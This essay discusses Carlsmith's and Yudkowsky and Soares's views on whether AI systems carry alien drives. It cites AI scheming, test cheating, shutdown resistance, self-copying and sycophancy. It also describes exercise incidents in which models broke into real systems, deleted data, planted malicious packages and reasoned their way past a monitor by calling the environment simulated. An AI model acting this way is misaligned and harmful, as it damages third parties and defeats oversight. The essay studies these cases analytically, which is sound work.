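Suppose an AI looking for the most profitable plan considers 1,000 dishonest ones, and a filter has a 99.9% chance of catching each one. The filter will miss at least one almost two times in three, assuming its errors are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Any dishonest plan it misses will be more profitable than the honest ones, so the AI will choose it. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how an AI's refusals will carry over to new cases, though he thinks rejecting an action may be less vulnerable to such search than pursuing an outcome.

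### What Carlsmith concedes

An AI with a long-term goal may find a harmful way to pursue it that isn't among the things it refuses to do. For example, an AI that won't lie may look for a way to gain control without lying. An AI with a perfectly human idea of honesty could do this too, so the problem doesn't depend on alien motives. But alien motives make it harder for people to guess which actions the AI will rule out.

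An AI's refusals also need the right strength. If it dislikes lying only a little, it will lie when the stakes are high enough. If it treats lying as absolutely forbidden, it may become so obsessed with avoiding any chance of saying something false that it is useless. Carlsmith thinks developers will have to find a balance.

Carlsmith's hopes also depend on informative tests. If one of an AI's strange drives grows into a long-term goal, the AI may behave well only until it has a real chance to take over. Its good behaviour would then be no evidence of what it would do with that chance. Carlsmith wants developers to increase an AI's abilities while it has no chance to take over, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. At the talk, somebody described a less orderly future in which AI researchers invent a new kind of system one week and their bosses want a million copies of it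 in charge of the research soon afterwards. Carlsmith accepted that safety methods developed for the old kind of system might not work on the new one.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that training will produce deep refusals. The commenter argues that people keep to norms largely because they want to think well of themselves, whereas developers will mostly train AIs to achieve results. Norms added to such an AI might restrict its plans without shaping how it makes them. This is plausible for a system trained mainly on outcomes, but the argument depends as much on what developers will do as on what they could do.

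Carlsmith calls relying on powerful agents with strange, poorly understood drives "extremely scary", and wants AI-assisted research to find a way to build superintelligence without doing so. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether failure is nearly certain.

### What have misbehaving AIs wanted?

If current AIs have strange drives, some of their misbehaviour should presumably serve strange ends. Carlsmith claims that, as of late 2025, nobody had seen an especially worrying case of such misbehaviour. AIs had deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but they mostly seemed to be trying to finish a task, protect an aim such as being harmless, act out a recognisable character or survive.

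In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares read much the same record as evidence of "weird, alien drives". An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and left itself secret notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where it was harder to spot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them.

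These examples support Carlsmith better than they support the book. Wanting to pass a test and wanting to protect someone are both easy to understand. In the Minecraft case, the aim was familiar, but walling someone in to protect them showed strange judgement.

A harder case is ChatGPT's habit of feeding some users' delusions, even though it says, when asked, that doing so is harmful. A trained tendency to agree with people could explain this. But Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ChatGPT might instead be pursuing a particular upbeat cadence in users' replies, or a mixture of things too peculiar to guess. They have no direct evidence for the cadence explanation, but nobody can rule it out from the conversations alone. The motives that researchers record will tend to be ones that people can already describe, as with the features they find inside networks.

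Carlsmith also complains that pessimists learn from AIs' bad behaviour but not from their good behaviour. The commenter replied that good behaviour is weak evidence against the pessimists' theory, since an AI that only wanted reward would also behave well while people could control it. That is true, but it means that years of good behaviour can do little to confirm or refute the theory. Cases in which an AI had a chance to do serious harm are more informative.

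### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises that required a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The models were told there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to plant a malicious program in PyPI, a public software library, and wait for its target to install it. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, which included searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users'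 records and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and during the session it also broke into someone else's machine.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It describes their behaviour as the reckless, narrow pursuit of an assigned task, aided by biased reasoning. This fits Carlsmith's account of earlier misbehaviour. Many people have cut corners to finish a job, and most have at some time believed something because it suited them.

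The bias was clearest in Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It now thinks this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote in their reasoning. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence only three times. At one point it reasoned that uploading the program to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident the internet around it was simulated.

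Mythos 5 appears to have learned roughly the right refusal, but it classified its own situation in a way that let it continue. This weakens the comparison with image classifiers, because an AI trying to finish a task gains something by deciding that a forbidden action is allowed this time, while a network that sorts photographs gains nothing by calling a dog a cat. Anthropic's experiments partly support this reading. A plain statement that a server was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the program by its original route, but weaker evidence did not. A reminder to stay within the exercise made the model stop 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier.

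The bias also affected the people and programs meant to catch such behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. It was also assessing its own product, and METR, an independent evaluation group, had only just agreed to investigate. Still, the evidence so far suggests that AIs have done real damage without any alien goal.

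### The dangers of a familiar mind

Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from human concepts, an unusual use of the term. By this definition, even the paperclip maker has a human-like motive if it means the same thing by "paperclip" as we do, but it would still be dangerous to anyone in its way.

Human motives can be dangerous too. Carlsmith asked his audience how they would feel about a human as an all-powerful dictator of the universe, and his own answer was "Not great." History offers plenty of evidence that people want power and often treat others worse once they have it. In a forum discussion of "Value is Fragile", a commenter observed that evolution also gave people a fear and hatred of outsiders, and that they seem most motivated when they have an enemy. If an AI learned its character from human writing, its training data would include descriptions of all these motives.

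An AI with a human-like character might behave badly because of its circumstances. Its developers can switch it off, copy it, watch its reasoning and retrain it to want different things. Carlsmith says that this would be a "really messed up" situation for a human, and that some safety measures would be wrong to use on a person. Someone treated like that might become resentful, or might lie to protect their values. If training gives an AI a character that reacts as people do, it could do the same, whether or not it feels anything. Developers could at least anticipate this, because they know how people respond to being locked up or brainwashed.

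Carlsmith suggests that an AI could act as a conscientious objector. It would refuse to take part in something abhorrent, but it would not sabotage attempts to retrain it or shut it down. Many people have refused immoral orders, but very few would then let someone change their values without resisting, so an AI that did both would have to be less like us in at least one respect.
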